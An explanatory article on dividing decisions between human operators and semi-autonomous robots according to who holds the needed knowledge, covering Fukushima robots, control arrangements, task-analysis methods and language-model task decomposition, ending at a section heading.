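# Dividing decisions between a human operator and a semi-autonomous robot by what each knows

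## Semi-autonomous robots and the decisions to be divided

A semi-autonomous robot can carry out some parts of its task alone but needs a person for others. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, planetary rovers and many inspection vehicles in nuclear plants. The robot's operator is the person who directs, supervises or helps it, on the spot or from a distance. Since neither does the whole job, someone has to settle which decisions each one makes. Engineers call this function allocation, the design decision about which functions go to people and which to machines. They often make it one sub-task at a time. A sub-task is a part of the task with its own goal, such as drilling one hole to mount a bracket.

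A person may be necessary for quite different reasons. Zilberstein (2015), in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems*, lists three. The person may be better at observing or inferring what is going on, as in driving. The person may be able to do something the robot cannot, such as climb stairs. Or both can do the job and the person does it more competently; his example is removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. A robot's lack of legs shows up on the drawing board. A gap in what it can work out about its surroundings may not show up until the robot has acted on it, and that makes knowledge the awkward part of the division. (For a machine, "knowing" means here only that its sensors or its program hold some information and its controller can use it.)

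### The trouble with full remote control

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation kept people out of the reactor buildings, so the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent in remote-controlled machines. One of them was Quince, a tracked robot that could climb stairs and cross debris. Its builders gave it a cable because they had tested radio links and concluded that wireless control would not be reliable inside the buildings, as Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues (2013) explain in *Emergency Response to the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Plants*.

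Asama (2021), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning*, reports that Quince then failed, on 24 June, to sample contaminated water in a basement or install a water gauge there. On 8 July it surveyed the third floor of Unit 2, with much better results. On 20 October it completed a survey of the fifth floor, but communication problems on the way back left it inoperable on the third. A magazine article, *Japan's Robots*, attributes the loss to a snapped cable.

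A robot that depends on its operator for every movement cannot return once the communication link fails. Zilberstein calls this a dead end, a state from which the system can no longer reach its goal even with human help. *Remote Technology for Accident Response and Decommissioning of Fukushima Daiichi* (Asama, 2024) lists communication failures, operating errors and radiation damage as the direct causes of robots becoming unrecoverable at the plant. Of these, only radiation damage would have threatened a self-sufficient robot in the same way.

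Even an unbroken link can be too slow. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, a late-1990s paper by Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, points out that the delay between sensing and acting can rule out remote control for dexterous work. If a tool slips, it will have moved further by the time the operator sees the slip and reacts.

Remote control also burdens the operator, who has to work out from camera pictures and instrument readings what is happening around the robot, what it means and what will happen next (situation awareness). Rea and Seo's review of remote-control interfaces, *Still Not Solved* (2022), found that a single robot in an extreme setting can need several specialised operators, who still have difficulty with basic collision avoidance. More sensors do not always help, because a person can attend to only so much at once.

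Work at Fukushima goes on in these conditions. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026), TEPCO pushed a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor's containment vessel on 2 October 2026 to cut away obstructing rails and cables and collect images. In two earlier rounds, it had brought out about 0.9 grams of melted fuel debris. The government and TEPCO plan to make the clean-up more autonomous by using AI-controlled robots, with about 400 billion yen of public money, according to Kim's Korean-language article *AI Robots for Decommissioning Japan's Fukushima Plant* (2026).

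### The trouble with full autonomy

A robot that acts on its own avoids the delay and spares the operator effort, but it may act quickly and precisely on a wrong reading of the scene. Zilberstein cites an example from Sebastian Thrun, who led the early stages of Google's self-driving car project. A car can ignore a plastic bag blowing across the road but must not ignore a police officer signalling traffic to stop. When Thrun gave the example in 2012, sensing and inference were not yet reliable enough to handle such cases. Cars have improved a great deal since, but a recent experiment with a drilling robot found the same kind of gap.

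Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, had a two-armed robot drill into a concrete plate, a laboratory stand-in for work high on a building's façade. They split the job into five sub-tasks: selecting the target, approaching it roughly, aligning the drill, drilling, and pulling back. Ten novices did the whole job by remote control with a virtual-reality headset. They also worked in a divided mode, in which the robot aligned the drill and drilled while they handled selecting, approaching and pulling back. In a third mode, the robot did the whole job alone. Remote control succeeded in 53 of 100 attempts, the divided mode in 82 of 100, and the robot alone in 96 of 100.

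The robot alone did better in the undisturbed scene, but the divided mode did better once the team disturbed the scene enough. With a quarter of the view blocked, the robot alone still led, succeeding in 91 attempts out of 100 against 81 for the divided mode. With half the view blocked, the divided mode led by 77 to 56, and with three quarters blocked, by 73 to 33. It also led under shifting coloured light. The autonomous program followed preset waypoints and could not replan, while the operators could look again, correct the target and restart a step.

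That last freedom makes the result a little harder to interpret, since some of the gap may come from the extra tries rather than the operators' better grasp of the scene. The robot also followed fixed rules, and one that learns might cope better with a blocked view. The team did not repeat full remote control in the disturbed scenes, so nobody knows how it would have ranked there. The divided mode more clearly reduced effort. On a standard questionnaire that scores perceived workload from 0 to 100, the ten operators averaged 61.7 under remote control and 32.9 in the divided mode.

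### Four arrangements of control

There are many ways to connect a person and a controller to the same robot, ranging between full human control and full autonomy. Four terms describe most of them.

Under **direct remote control**, or teleoperation, the operator commands every movement and the robot carries it out.

Under **shared control** both act at once. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems (2024)* describes a user and an assisting algorithm who control the robot simultaneously. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum, which Chen and colleagues write, in essence, as

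*u* = *α u*ₕ + *β u*ᵣ, with *α* + *β* = 1.

Here *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ᵣ is the command from the robot's own controller, and *u* is what the motors receive. Setting *α* to 1 gives pure remote control, and 0 gives pure autonomy. The weights may change during a task. *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance (2025)* reports a test with a legged robot in which the automatic controller's weight fell from 0.3 to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. The robot came no nearer than 0.25 metres to the centre of an obstacle, compared with 0.16 metres under human control alone, and nine of the ten operators preferred shared control for long shifts. Many such systems must first estimate where the operator wants to go and then set how strongly to steer that way, so a wrong estimate can make the robot interfere with the operator's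 steering.

Under **traded control**, the operator and the robot take turns. The robot may take over and carry out an entire sub-task, which is how *Natural Gradient Shared Control (2020)* uses the term, or the operator may take over for a difficult part and then return control to the robot. Each transfer of control is a handover.

Under **supervisory control**, a person sets goals for a machine that acts by itself, monitors it, and steps in when needed. *C3A (2017)*, a paper on an intelligent wheelchair, notes that this may be necessary when the robot and human are far apart or when one person looks after many robots.

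Writers use these terms loosely. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* counts turn-taking as a kind of shared control, and Chen and colleagues call their divided drilling "shared" although the operator and the robot mostly had separate sub-tasks. A working system may also switch between several arrangements in an hour.

### Fast decisions on board, slow ones with the person

According to Kortenkamp and colleagues, early semi-autonomous robots made the fast, reactive decisions on board and left the slow, deliberative ones to a distant human. This division accommodates delay, because a command that arrives two seconds late can still send the robot to the next room to inspect, though it cannot prevent a collision. But Kortenkamp's team found that these systems typically did little on board beyond avoiding obstacles, gave the human hardly any help with the larger decisions, and did not let anyone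 change the human's share of the work while it was under way.

The team's own answer was 3T, a control architecture with three tiers, which they used on robots at NASA's Johnson Space Center. The bottom, reactive tier consists of skills, small programs for things like grasping or tracking an object, which read the sensors and drive the motors, often many times a second. The middle tier switches skills on and off in the right order, watches for signs that a step has worked, and tries another method if it has not. The top tier plans how to reach a goal. It reasons about resources and time, produces a list of steps, and replans when events make the list out of date.

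A person could give input at any of these layers. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (1997), Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues matched five degrees of human involvement to the places where the person's input reaches the robot. Their "guided" control is a form of shared control, and their "teaming" goes beyond supervision.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Where the person enters |
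|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Commands every movement | The motors, bypassing all three layers |
| Guided | Steers throughout, while the robot avoids obstacles or handles the grasping | Skills |
| Traded | Takes complete control for a hard sub-task, then returns it | Skills and sequencing |
| Supervisory | Watches, stops the robot or rearranges its tasks | Sequencing |
| Teaming | Works alongside the robot and communicates with it about goals | Planning |

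The later paper applies this to a mock experiment bay for a space station, where a robot arm had to unbolt a cover, change a battery, tighten two bolts and handle a set of crystals. At the planning layer, astronauts could rearrange the schedule but not change the built-in safety limits. At the sequencing layer, the software could prompt the operator before each basic action to choose whether the robot or the human should do it. At the lowest layer, the operator could drive the arm from a control panel. Some of the division came from the robot's physical limits. The arm was too clumsy to remove a protective blanket, so a person had to do it by hand. Other decisions were divided by expertise. The robot used colour to pick out the crystals that were ready and held each one up to a camera, and a human expert decided whether to keep or replace it.

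When a human takes control in mid-task and then gives it back, the robot has no record of what the human did. Kortenkamp and colleagues mention a fastener that the person forgets to secure, or a tool that ends up at a slightly different angle. In their simulated space station, an operator who means to grasp a light with the robot's left arm commands the right arm by mistake, and the right arm grasps a fire extinguisher. The sequencer keeps waiting for a left-hand grasp, so the robot does not move on to the next step. A camera check then updates the robot's memory with the extinguisher's new position. Without that check, the robot would resume work with incorrect information about what it was holding.

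The urgency of a decision is a poor guide to whether the operator or the robot should make it, because urgency does not determine which of them has the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether to stop for the figure in the road is urgent, but it depends on context that a person understands at a glance. The robot's own vision system has to find the exact position of the battery's handle, even though that is not urgent.

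### Moving the decision or moving the knowledge

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. Jensen and Meckling argue in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* that some knowledge is costly to transfer, and that this cost leads firms to leave decisions to the people who hold it. A head office could ask every shop floor for a report, but letting the shop floor decide is often cheaper. The firm then needs a way to check how the shop floor uses that freedom.

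With robots, too, designers can either assign a decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge or send that knowledge to whoever makes the decision. On-board obstacle avoidance is an example of the first approach, and much of the equipment around remote control serves the second. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response (2022)* describes a nuclear emergency exercise in which a small second robot followed the main one just to give the operator an outside view of it. Asama shows a system that combines the pictures from four wide-angle cameras on a robot into an artificial bird's-eye view. But radiation can disable these cameras where the operator most needs them. In a radiation test, the first of the four failed after 23 minutes, though the system could still build the view from the other three.

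Sharing knowledge takes time even between two people in the same room. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems*, Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues (2026) had eight pairs of people operate a simulated drone and a simulated ground robot in a nuclear plant. The drone could locate a radiation source but not touch anything, and the ground robot could close the valve but had no radiation sensor. The pairs finished in 292.8 seconds on average when all the camera views were on a common display, and in 385.1 seconds when they had separate screens and had to tell each other what they saw. Eight pairs is a small sample, but a minute and a half is a long delay for people in the same room, and a robot on a weak link has a much narrower channel than speech.

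The knowledge needed for a decision is divided between the operator and the robot, and each way of combining it has drawbacks. Views differ on what should settle who decides. One is comparative ability, which gives each function to whichever party performs it better. Scales of automation developed alongside this idea. Another view considers the kind of reasoning the decision requires, whether a practised response, the application of a rule or fresh thought about an unfamiliar situation. Advocates of joint work doubt that a clean split is possible and would design the work so that the robot and the operator knowingly depend on each other. Others would use the robot's own confidence, so that it acts when it is sure and asks when it is not. Some hold that certain decisions belong to people however well a machine would make them, because a person must be able to answer for the result. This requirement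 is called meaningful human control.

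## Breaking a task into sub-tasks and listing the knowledge each one needs

To divide decisions according to who knows what, a designer first needs a list of the decisions in the job and the facts each one depends on. Task analysis produces that list by systematically breaking the job into sub-tasks and identifying the decisions and knowledge each one requires. Most of its methods began as ways to study human workers in factories and control rooms, and roboticists later adapted some of them to machines.

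### Hierarchical task analysis

Hierarchical task analysis, a widely used method, dates from the 1960s. Annett (2003), in *Hierarchical Task Analysis*, explains that he and his colleagues first used it to plan training for people who ran steel and petrochemical plants. Older methods broke a job down into the worker's physical movements, which gave little insight into jobs that mostly involve watching instruments and deciding what to do.

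The analyst starts from the goal of the task, stated as a condition that someone could check, and splits it into sub-goals, which can be split again. At every level, the sub-goals should together cover the goal above them without overlapping. Annett calls the basic unit an operation. It has a goal, an input (the circumstances in which the goal becomes active), an action, and feedback that shows when the goal has been reached. For hammering a nail, the input is a nail that sticks out, the action is a hammer blow, and the feedback is a nail flush with the wood. The human or the robot has to perceive both the input and the feedback, so a robot that can swing the hammer but cannot tell when the nail is flush still needs help.

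A plan gives the order of the operations. It may be a fixed sequence, a rule for choosing ("if *x*, do this; if *y*, do that"), or an instruction to do several things at once. Annett reprints an analysis of a supermarket checkout with five operations at the top level: set up the till, deal with customers, close the till, clean the conveyor after a spill, and call the supervisor about anything else. "Enter price" is three levels down, and its plan tests whether the goods are loose, whether the bar code is missing, and whether the bar code fails to read. Each test is a small decision that requires the cashier to know a particular fact.

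An analyst could keep splitting a task forever, so needs a rule for stopping. Annett's general rule is to stop when the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure, *p* × *c*, is acceptably low. In practice both numbers are often estimates. Suppose a drilling robot makes a crooked hole once in 50 attempts and each one costs 200 euros to repair. The expected cost is 0.02 × 200 = 4 euros a hole, which may well justify analysing the alignment of the drill in more detail. If pulling the drill back fails once in 1,000 attempts and each failure costs 20 euros, the expected cost is 2 cents an attempt, and the analyst can leave that operation whole.

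Annett points out that either a human or a machine can perform an operation, and Stanton's *Hierarchical task analysis* (2006) lists function allocation among the method's uses. But the task tree does not determine whether a human or a machine should perform each one. In a 1982 study of air traffic control that Annett describes, the analyst divided the work only as far as tasks that controllers could recognise and judge as especially demanding or satisfying. Those judgements helped identify which tasks to consider automating.

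### From a driving manoeuvre to a list of facts

*How Task Analysis Can Be Used to Derive and Organize the Knowledge* (Barbera, Albus and colleagues, 2004), written by engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes six steps for working out from a driving task which sensors a self-driving vehicle would need. It assumes that what the vehicle has to sense depends on the current step of the task. For example, a car must check the road far ahead when it is about to overtake, but not when it is parking.

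The engineers first collect knowledge from driving manuals, traffic codes and drivers who talk through trips they remember. They turn it into a tree of commands. "Go to the post office" breaks down into turns and stretches of road. A stretch of road breaks down into manoeuvres such as "pass vehicle in front", and these break down into simpler ones such as "change to left lane". The lowest-level commands are to turn, accelerate and slow down.

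In the second step, the engineers assign the commands to a hierarchy of software control modules, which they build from the bottom up. The brake, throttle and transmission each have a module, and a speed-control module coordinates the three. Another module above it coordinates speed with steering. Higher modules deal with manoeuvres, stretches of the route and the destination.

In the third step, the engineers write a state table for each command a module can receive. Every line pairs a situation with the next command to send. This is the table for overtaking on a two-lane road:

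| Current state and situation | Command sent | New state |
|---|---|---|
| New plan | Follow lane | S1 |
| S1 and ConditionsGoodToPass | Change to left lane | S2 |
| S2 and InPassingLane | Follow lane | S3 |
| S3 and ClearOfPassedVehicle | Change to right lane | S4 |
| S4 and ReturnedToLane | Follow lane (done) | S0 |

The state labels make the lines apply in order. In state S1, only the line that begins with S1 can apply, and only when conditions are good for passing. Until then, the car stays in its lane behind the slower vehicle. The module therefore has to check very few rules at any moment, even though the full set of driving rules is very large.

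"ConditionsGoodToPass" is so far only a name. In the fourth step the engineers ask drivers what they would have to know about the world to call the conditions good, and they sort the answers into groups. For overtaking they found about 35 items in five groups:

| Group | Some of the things that must be true |
|---|---|
| LegalToPass | The lane markings allow it; there is no intersection, bridge, tunnel or rail crossing in the passing zone |
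| EnvironmentSafeToPass | The road is not too slippery; the weather does not hide the view |
| SituationInFrontOKtoPass | No hill or curve blocks the view; there is no cyclist; there is room to return to the lane |
| SituationInBackOKtoPass | The vehicle behind is not tailgating, closing rapidly or trying to pass |
| OnComingTrafficOKtoPass | The next oncoming vehicle is far enough away; oncoming vehicles are behaving normally |

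Every item in all five groups must be true. The list does not specify how a program should weigh or calculate the items. A more aggressive driver, for instance, might accept a shorter passing zone, which changes what counts as "in the passing zone" for many of the other items. Barbera and colleagues call the best way to represent such calculations an open research question.

The fifth step connects each item to things a sensor can detect. To confirm there is no rail crossing in the passing zone, the vehicle could look for the X-shaped crossing sign (the crossbuck), warning lights, a gate, signs beside or painted on the road, the tracks, or the train. The engineers also record the features that identify each object, such as the length and width of the crossbuck's boards, and those that show its state, such as whether a gate is lowered.

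The sixth step works out how finely the sensors must see. On a road with traffic at 75 kilometres per hour, the passing zone could easily be 200 metres long, so the vehicle must be able to recognise the crossbuck from that distance. Its boards are 9 inches wide, or 0.229 metres. For a small object, the angle it spans in radians is roughly its width divided by its distance:

*θ* ≈ 0.229 m / 200 m ≈ 0.00114 radians ≈ 0.066°

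Barbera and colleagues round the angle spanned by a 9-inch board of the sign to 0.07 degrees. (A diagram in the same paper gives 0.11 degrees at 600 feet, which does not fit a 9-inch board.) A camera with a 60-degree view would need about 900 pixels across for one pixel to span the board. Barbera and colleagues call their figure an absolute minimum, and recognising the sign's shape would in practice take several pixels across each board. On a slower road where the passing zone is only 100 metres long, the board spans about 0.13 degrees, so a camera with half the resolution would do.

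The decision about overtaking is now a requirement that an engineer can check against a catalogue of cameras. If no available sensor meets it, the designers learn early that the vehicle cannot make this decision alone. The paper described weak sensing as one of the biggest obstacles to autonomous driving at the time.

The first three steps yield what the paper calls task knowledge, which is how to do something, such as the order of actions and the conditions for moving from one to the next. The last three yield world knowledge, which concerns the present situation. A driver may have plenty of one without the other. For example, someone who has overtaken many times has the task knowledge, but in fog lacks the world knowledge to do it safely.

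### Who should know each fact

The NIST method derives what must be known, but not who should know it. Barbera and colleagues wanted an autonomous vehicle, so every module in their hierarchy is software, and every fact has to reach it through a sensor or a map. Their list would be equally useful for a vehicle with a remote operator, but someone would have to go through it again and mark who should know each item.

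The vehicle can measure the distance to an oncoming car with radar faster and more accurately than a person can judge it from video. A person might do better at judging whether oncoming vehicles are "behaving normally", which is much vaguer. The crossbuck is harder to assign because a remote operator sees the road through the vehicle's own cameras, and can't see a sign that is too small for them to resolve. The operator could still help by knowing the road or looking at a map, but the vehicle could store the same map.

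Splitting the list also affects who can approve or refuse overtaking. Because every item must be true, a single false one rules it out. A vehicle that detects ice can rightly refuse whatever the operator thinks of the traffic, and an operator who sees a cyclist about to swerve can refuse whatever the radar shows. But if each party holds half of the facts, neither knows enough to approve alone, so they have to exchange information before the vehicle pulls out. Researchers who study action and knowledge would say that neither party meets the knowledge preconditions of the manoeuvre.

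A simple way to extend the NIST list is therefore to add columns for who can obtain each fact, how reliably and how fast. Designers of joint human-robot work use similar interdependence tables to record who can do each sub-task and who can support them. The operator's columns require a separate analysis because an operator supervising a vehicle needs different information from a program steering it.

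### Listing what the operator needs to know

Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, developed goal-directed task analysis to find out what people need to know to make decisions in changing conditions. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a guide to it by Debra Jones and Endsley. The analyst lists a person's goals, then the decisions those goals require, then the information needed for those decisions. The analysis does not put these in time order, because people switch back and forth between goals as the situation changes.

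Analysts usually find three to six main goals under the overall one and then break these into sub-goals. Under each sub-goal they write the questions the person has to answer to reach it. These should be questions that call for judgement, such as how the weather will affect friendly forces, and a question with a yes-or-no answer normally does not qualify. (One of the guide's own examples, "Can I safely deploy my assets?", breaks this rule.) Under each question come the facts needed to answer it, sorted by Endsley's three levels of situation awareness:

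- Level 1, perception: the basic data, such as an aircraft's altitude.
- Level 2, comprehension: what the data mean together, such as how far the aircraft is from its assigned altitude.
- Level 3, projection: what will happen next, such as how far apart two aircraft will be further along their paths.

Experts tend to answer in level 1 terms. When a controller says "altitude", the interviewer has to ask what it is for to learn that the controller needs to know the deviation from the assigned altitude. Sometimes the expert instead names a judgement, such as an army officer's "enemy strengths", and the interviewer has to ask which facts make it up. Some needs recur so often that the analyst defines them once, as a block, and refers back to them. The weather block in an analysis for army intelligence officers has more than twenty entries, including icing, tides and phases of the moon.

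The guide tells analysts to record what the person would ideally like to know, even if no current equipment can supply it, and to leave out how the person gets the information. For example, a pilot navigates very differently in an automated cockpit but still needs to know where the aircraft is and how far it has strayed from its course. Similarly, handing the steering to a semi-autonomous robot removes actions from the operator's job, but the operator still needs to know where the robot is as long as they remain responsible for where it goes.

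*Adapting GOMS to Model Human-Robot Interaction*, a book chapter on techniques for evaluating robots, reports that Julie Adams used the method in 2005 to establish what officers of the Nashville police bomb squad needed from their interaction with robots. An officer's goal might be to make a suspicious package safe, and one decision might be how to approach it. The officer would then need to know how far away the package is (level 1), whether the robot can get a firm footing there (level 2), and what its arm will hit if it turns (level 3). A designer can check which of these the robot's display already shows. The officer may be guessing the rest from a camera picture.

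According to *Understanding Human Decision-Making when Controlling UAVs*, a paper on drone operators, studies like those of Adams and her colleagues have become less common, and computational models now dominate research on human decisions in this field. But Yu, Jiamsanguanwong and Soh (2025) still included goal-directed task analysis in *Toward Intuitive Interaction*, a study of robot control through extended-reality displays, because overall measures such as completion time often don't show which part of the work is demanding.

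### Knowledge that the robot itself makes necessary

An analysis of how people now do bomb disposal or driving will miss some of what a robot's operator has to know. *Task-Shaping*, a short guide for designers, makes the general point that new technology changes how people do a task, so designers should also consider how people will do it afterwards. For example, the supervisor of a self-driving car may have to work out whether the car has mistaken a shadow for a pothole. A driver at the wheel never has to do this, and the driving manual doesn't cover it.

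The knowledge a person needs depends partly on their role. In 2003 Jean Scholtz, then a researcher at NIST, distinguished five roles: supervisor, operator, mechanic, teammate and bystander. She uses "operator" more narrowly than usual, for someone who adjusts or takes over the robot's behaviour when it is not acting acceptably. This operator needs to see the robot's model of its surroundings and its current plan. A supervisor needs an overview of the mission and early notice that a robot is in difficulty. A mechanic needs to know whether a fault is in the hardware. A teammate needs to know what the robot can do and is about to do, and a bystander mainly needs to know whether it will stop. One person may take on several of these roles in an afternoon, and a display designed for a supervisor may lack information the same person needs as a mechanic.

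*Adapting GOMS to Model Human-Robot Interaction* reports that in 2004 Scholtz and colleagues used a technique of Endsley's for measuring situation awareness to test whether supervisors of robotic vehicles knew when a vehicle was in trouble.

Freeman and MacMillan (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Control of Robotic Systems*, consider what a person must know about a military system that advises a commander and shares control of robotic forces. They doubt that anyone can form a complete mental picture of such a system during a battle, but a partial one may be enough. Operators need a rough idea of which situations the system can recognise. They need to know in detail how it behaves only in the situations it recognises well, which may be few.

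Their Relational Knowledge Framework sorts the contact between operator and system into seven classes. The first two columns below summarise each class, and the third gives one of their design suggestions.

| What the operator does | What the operator must know | What the display could show |
|---|---|---|
| Configures the system | What it can do and under which conditions it works reliably | Important factors that the system does not take into account |
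| Enters data | Which real events correspond to which inputs | The object on the map whose values are being edited |
| Reviews recommendations | When to ask for an explanation, and how an edit may improve or spoil a plan | Gaps in the information and untested assumptions |
| Monitors the mission | Which departures from the plan are serious | The planned route, with limits of confidence |
| Monitors the system | What normal performance looks like | Current performance against the norm |
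| Takes direct control | When and how to transfer control, and how to drive the robot | Who is in control now |
| Balances the workload | What the other duties will demand, and which tasks can wait | (no suggestion given) |

Much of the middle column concerns relationships, such as those between the plan and the present state of the battle or between an input and the system's advice. An operator who does not know which inputs matter may waste scarce time entering data that do not change the advice. Freeman and MacMillan based the framework on observations of military experiments and on their own project work, and they report no test of whether displays designed this way improve performance. Still, the classes describe what must be added to the NIST list when a person works with the vehicle. To share the overtaking decision, the operator would have to know about the road and how far to trust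 what the vehicle reports about it.

### What experts leave out

All these methods rely heavily on what experts can put into words, but experts do much of their work without noticing how. Annett describes a case he observed himself, in which skilled operators could not say which cues they used for an important decision. In an experiment, the investigators blocked one source of information after another and found that an operator was unconsciously listening to the machinery rather than looking at the product. If an engineer had moved that job to a remote control room with excellent cameras but no microphone, the operator would have lost the cue and might not have been able to say what was missing.

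Other knowledge is conscious but never written in a manual. Hoffman describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of a building downtown. If she could not see the tenth floor by 10 a.m., pilots would not be able to take off until after lunch. An analyst who studied only documents would never find this rule, and a sensor designer who relied on the official procedures would have no reason to point a camera at the building.

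In *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, Leahy and Siu (2024) discuss how to identify the knowledge a robot needs, starting from a shortened interview method with three parts. The expert divides the task into three to six steps and marks the mentally demanding ones, then explains how they make decisions, and finally talks through a difficult scenario. Leahy and Siu recommend that engineers also observe experts at work, because more skilled people tend to mention less of the low-level detail, and robots need more of that detail than human trainees do. A person who sees a sleeping baby will move quietly without being told, and a person asked for milk will look for a refrigerator, but an engineer has to build both expectations into the robot in some form.

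Leahy and Siu therefore propose "robot task analysis", which adds a grid to the interviews. The grid pairs common human expectations with parts of the robot, and the design team considers each combination. For example, people expect others to move efficiently towards a goal, but a robot that searches by probability may take a path that looks aimless. The designers should then either change the search or explain it to the operator beforehand. Leahy and Siu argue for the method in theory and leave practical testing to later work.

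In *Goal Directed Task Analysis*, a reply on a professional forum, Endsley (2024) notes that different experts naturally focus on different goals and decisions, so analysts should use each interview to fill gaps in the draft. But if all the experts rely on a sound without noticing it, later interviews are no more likely to reveal it than the first. Analysts are more likely to discover it by watching the experts work, or by taking information away and seeing what fails.

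Analysts also make errors. Annett cites a survey of 30 task analyses in the defence industry. Only half specified a stopping rule, and a minority reported how the analysts had arrived at their recommendations. In another study, students with some training in hierarchical task analysis analysed painting a door or making a cup of tea, and most did poorly. More training improved the results but did not remove the problems. Annett also concedes that analysts rarely, if ever, publish tests of whether their recommendations worked. His best evidence for the method is that people have kept using it for decades, which is rather weak support for relying on it in a robot that could hurt someone.

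### Situations nobody listed

Even a careful analysis covers only the situations that somebody thought of. If the engineers leave a line out of a state table like the one for overtaking, no rule may apply, and the car keeps doing whatever it was doing. Leaving out a condition can instead make the car pull out when it should not, because the remaining conditions may all be true. For instance, the printed list for overtaking includes pedestrians and cyclists but not horse riders, so a program that followed it literally could overtake beside a nervous horse.

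A supervisor may notice that a car is stuck, but a forgotten condition is harder to catch because the software detects no problem and so does not request help. The designer therefore has a reason to keep a person watching some decisions even when the robot can supply every fact on the list.

Broad conditions such as "vehicles driving normally" cover some unforeseen cases, but only because they leave the difficult part undefined. A person can judge whether a weaving car or a lorry shedding its load is driving normally, but a program needs a definition or a set of examples to learn from. Analysts often use such words when they can no longer list the knowledge required and are relying on judgement instead, so these items are good candidates to assign to the operator.

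### Robots that learn without a task tree

Many newer robots have no state table. They use a neural network, trained on examples, that turns camera images more or less directly into movements. The network has no line labelled ConditionsGoodToPass, so engineers can't read off which facts it uses, or assign one of them to the operator and leave the rest with the robot. They can still use the task analysis for testing, by making one of the 35 listed items false at a time and checking whether the car stays in its lane. Barbera and colleagues intended their lists partly for this kind of use, as specifications for qualifying vehicles for particular driving tasks.

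Another option is to build sub-tasks into the learning system. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) describes agents for cooperative games that learn within an explicit hierarchy of sub-tasks shared with their human partners. According to the paper, this should help communication, since people find it much easier to talk about sub-tasks than about single actions. However, engineers must do extra work on the hierarchy and on the settings for training each part. The paper refers to human-factors research, including Annett's, for ways to create the hierarchy.

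### Decomposition by language models

Making a task tree by hand takes a lot of time, so *The development and testing of a semi-automated Hierarchical Task Analysis process* (2016) presented an early attempt to automate it. Researchers now ask large language models to split tasks. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) concludes that decomposition by human designers works well for familiar processes and lets them build in checks for known weaknesses, but is too rigid to adapt to each new request. If someone tells a household robot to "get the kitchen ready for guests", a designer may not have drawn a tree for that request in advance.

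Measured error rates vary widely with the test. *A Roadmap to Guide the Integration of LLMs in Hierarchical Planning* (2025) tested a basic language-model planner, with none of the known techniques for improving its answers, on problems from 15 domains. The planner failed to produce a feasible plan for nearly 70% of the problems. It produced a correct plan for only 4% and a feasible decomposition for 3%, and never both for the same problem. Much of the difficulty was in keeping to the required format.

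*Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs* (2025) describes a related test in which a language model had to write the formal description of a task for separate planning software. The description had valid syntax in 20% of the classical problems, which have no hierarchy, and results were markedly worse for hierarchical problems. The test material spelled out the elements of the classical problems, but the model had to work out the hierarchy itself. The paper adds that a description can lead to a valid plan without matching the intended task.

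Language models plan better when the system around them does more of the structuring. In the household tests of *HELP* (2025), ordinary language-model planners remained stable only on plans of up to four actions, such as going to an object, picking it up, moving and putting it down. They also had trouble detecting when a task was complete, and when asked only to hold something, they often tried to put it down before stopping. A planner that worked in layers lost only a little accuracy as the plans grew longer.

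The highest scores come from *SwiftBot* (2026), a platform that splits robot jobs into pieces of software and distributes them among computers. Its authors measured how accurately different models split the jobs and how many of the sub-tasks that could run at the same time they identified as such. Converted into errors, the results were:

| Model | Errors in decomposition | Parallel sub-tasks missed | Average time |
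|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.7% | 8.5% | 1.28 s |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.9% | 10.2% | 1.04 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.8% | 17.6% | 0.45 s |

Missing a parallel sub-task mostly slows the work down. Getting a dependency wrong can be worse, because the robot may then start a step before the one it relies on has finished. *SwiftBot* sends simple jobs to a small, cheap model and difficult ones to a larger model. These models all date from 2024 and newer ones are much more capable, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the best current models would perform. The four studies also can't be compared directly, because each defined success differently.

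The bigger gap for dividing decisions is that the studies mostly measured whether a model split a job correctly and put the pieces in a workable order, which corresponds to the first three NIST steps. They provide much less evidence on whether it would find all the facts behind a condition like ConditionsGoodToPass, or identify a fact that the operator has and the robot does not.

A test from the nuclear industry gives some reason for caution about using a language model for this analysis. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 write scenarios in which a tube ruptures in a reactor's steam generator, and then analyse how operators might fail. Two experts in the analysis method reviewed the result. The scenarios were technically coherent and the model's output showed broad knowledge of the subject, but according to the abstract, it mixed up concepts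 from different methods and omitted formal task analysis steps that the method requires. The reviewers could spot the missing steps because a published document lists them. Someone checking a model's list of conditions for a new robot job will usually have no such document, and will have to find the omissions by watching people do the work.

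## When a party knows enough to act or to supervise

Task analysis identifies the facts that a decision depends on. To tell whether the robot or the operator has enough information to make the decision, a designer also needs an exact test of what counts as knowing a fact. Logicians and computer scientists who study systems of several agents have such a test. They use "agent" to mean anything that acts on information, such as a person, a robot or a single program.

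### A definition of knowledge that fits machines

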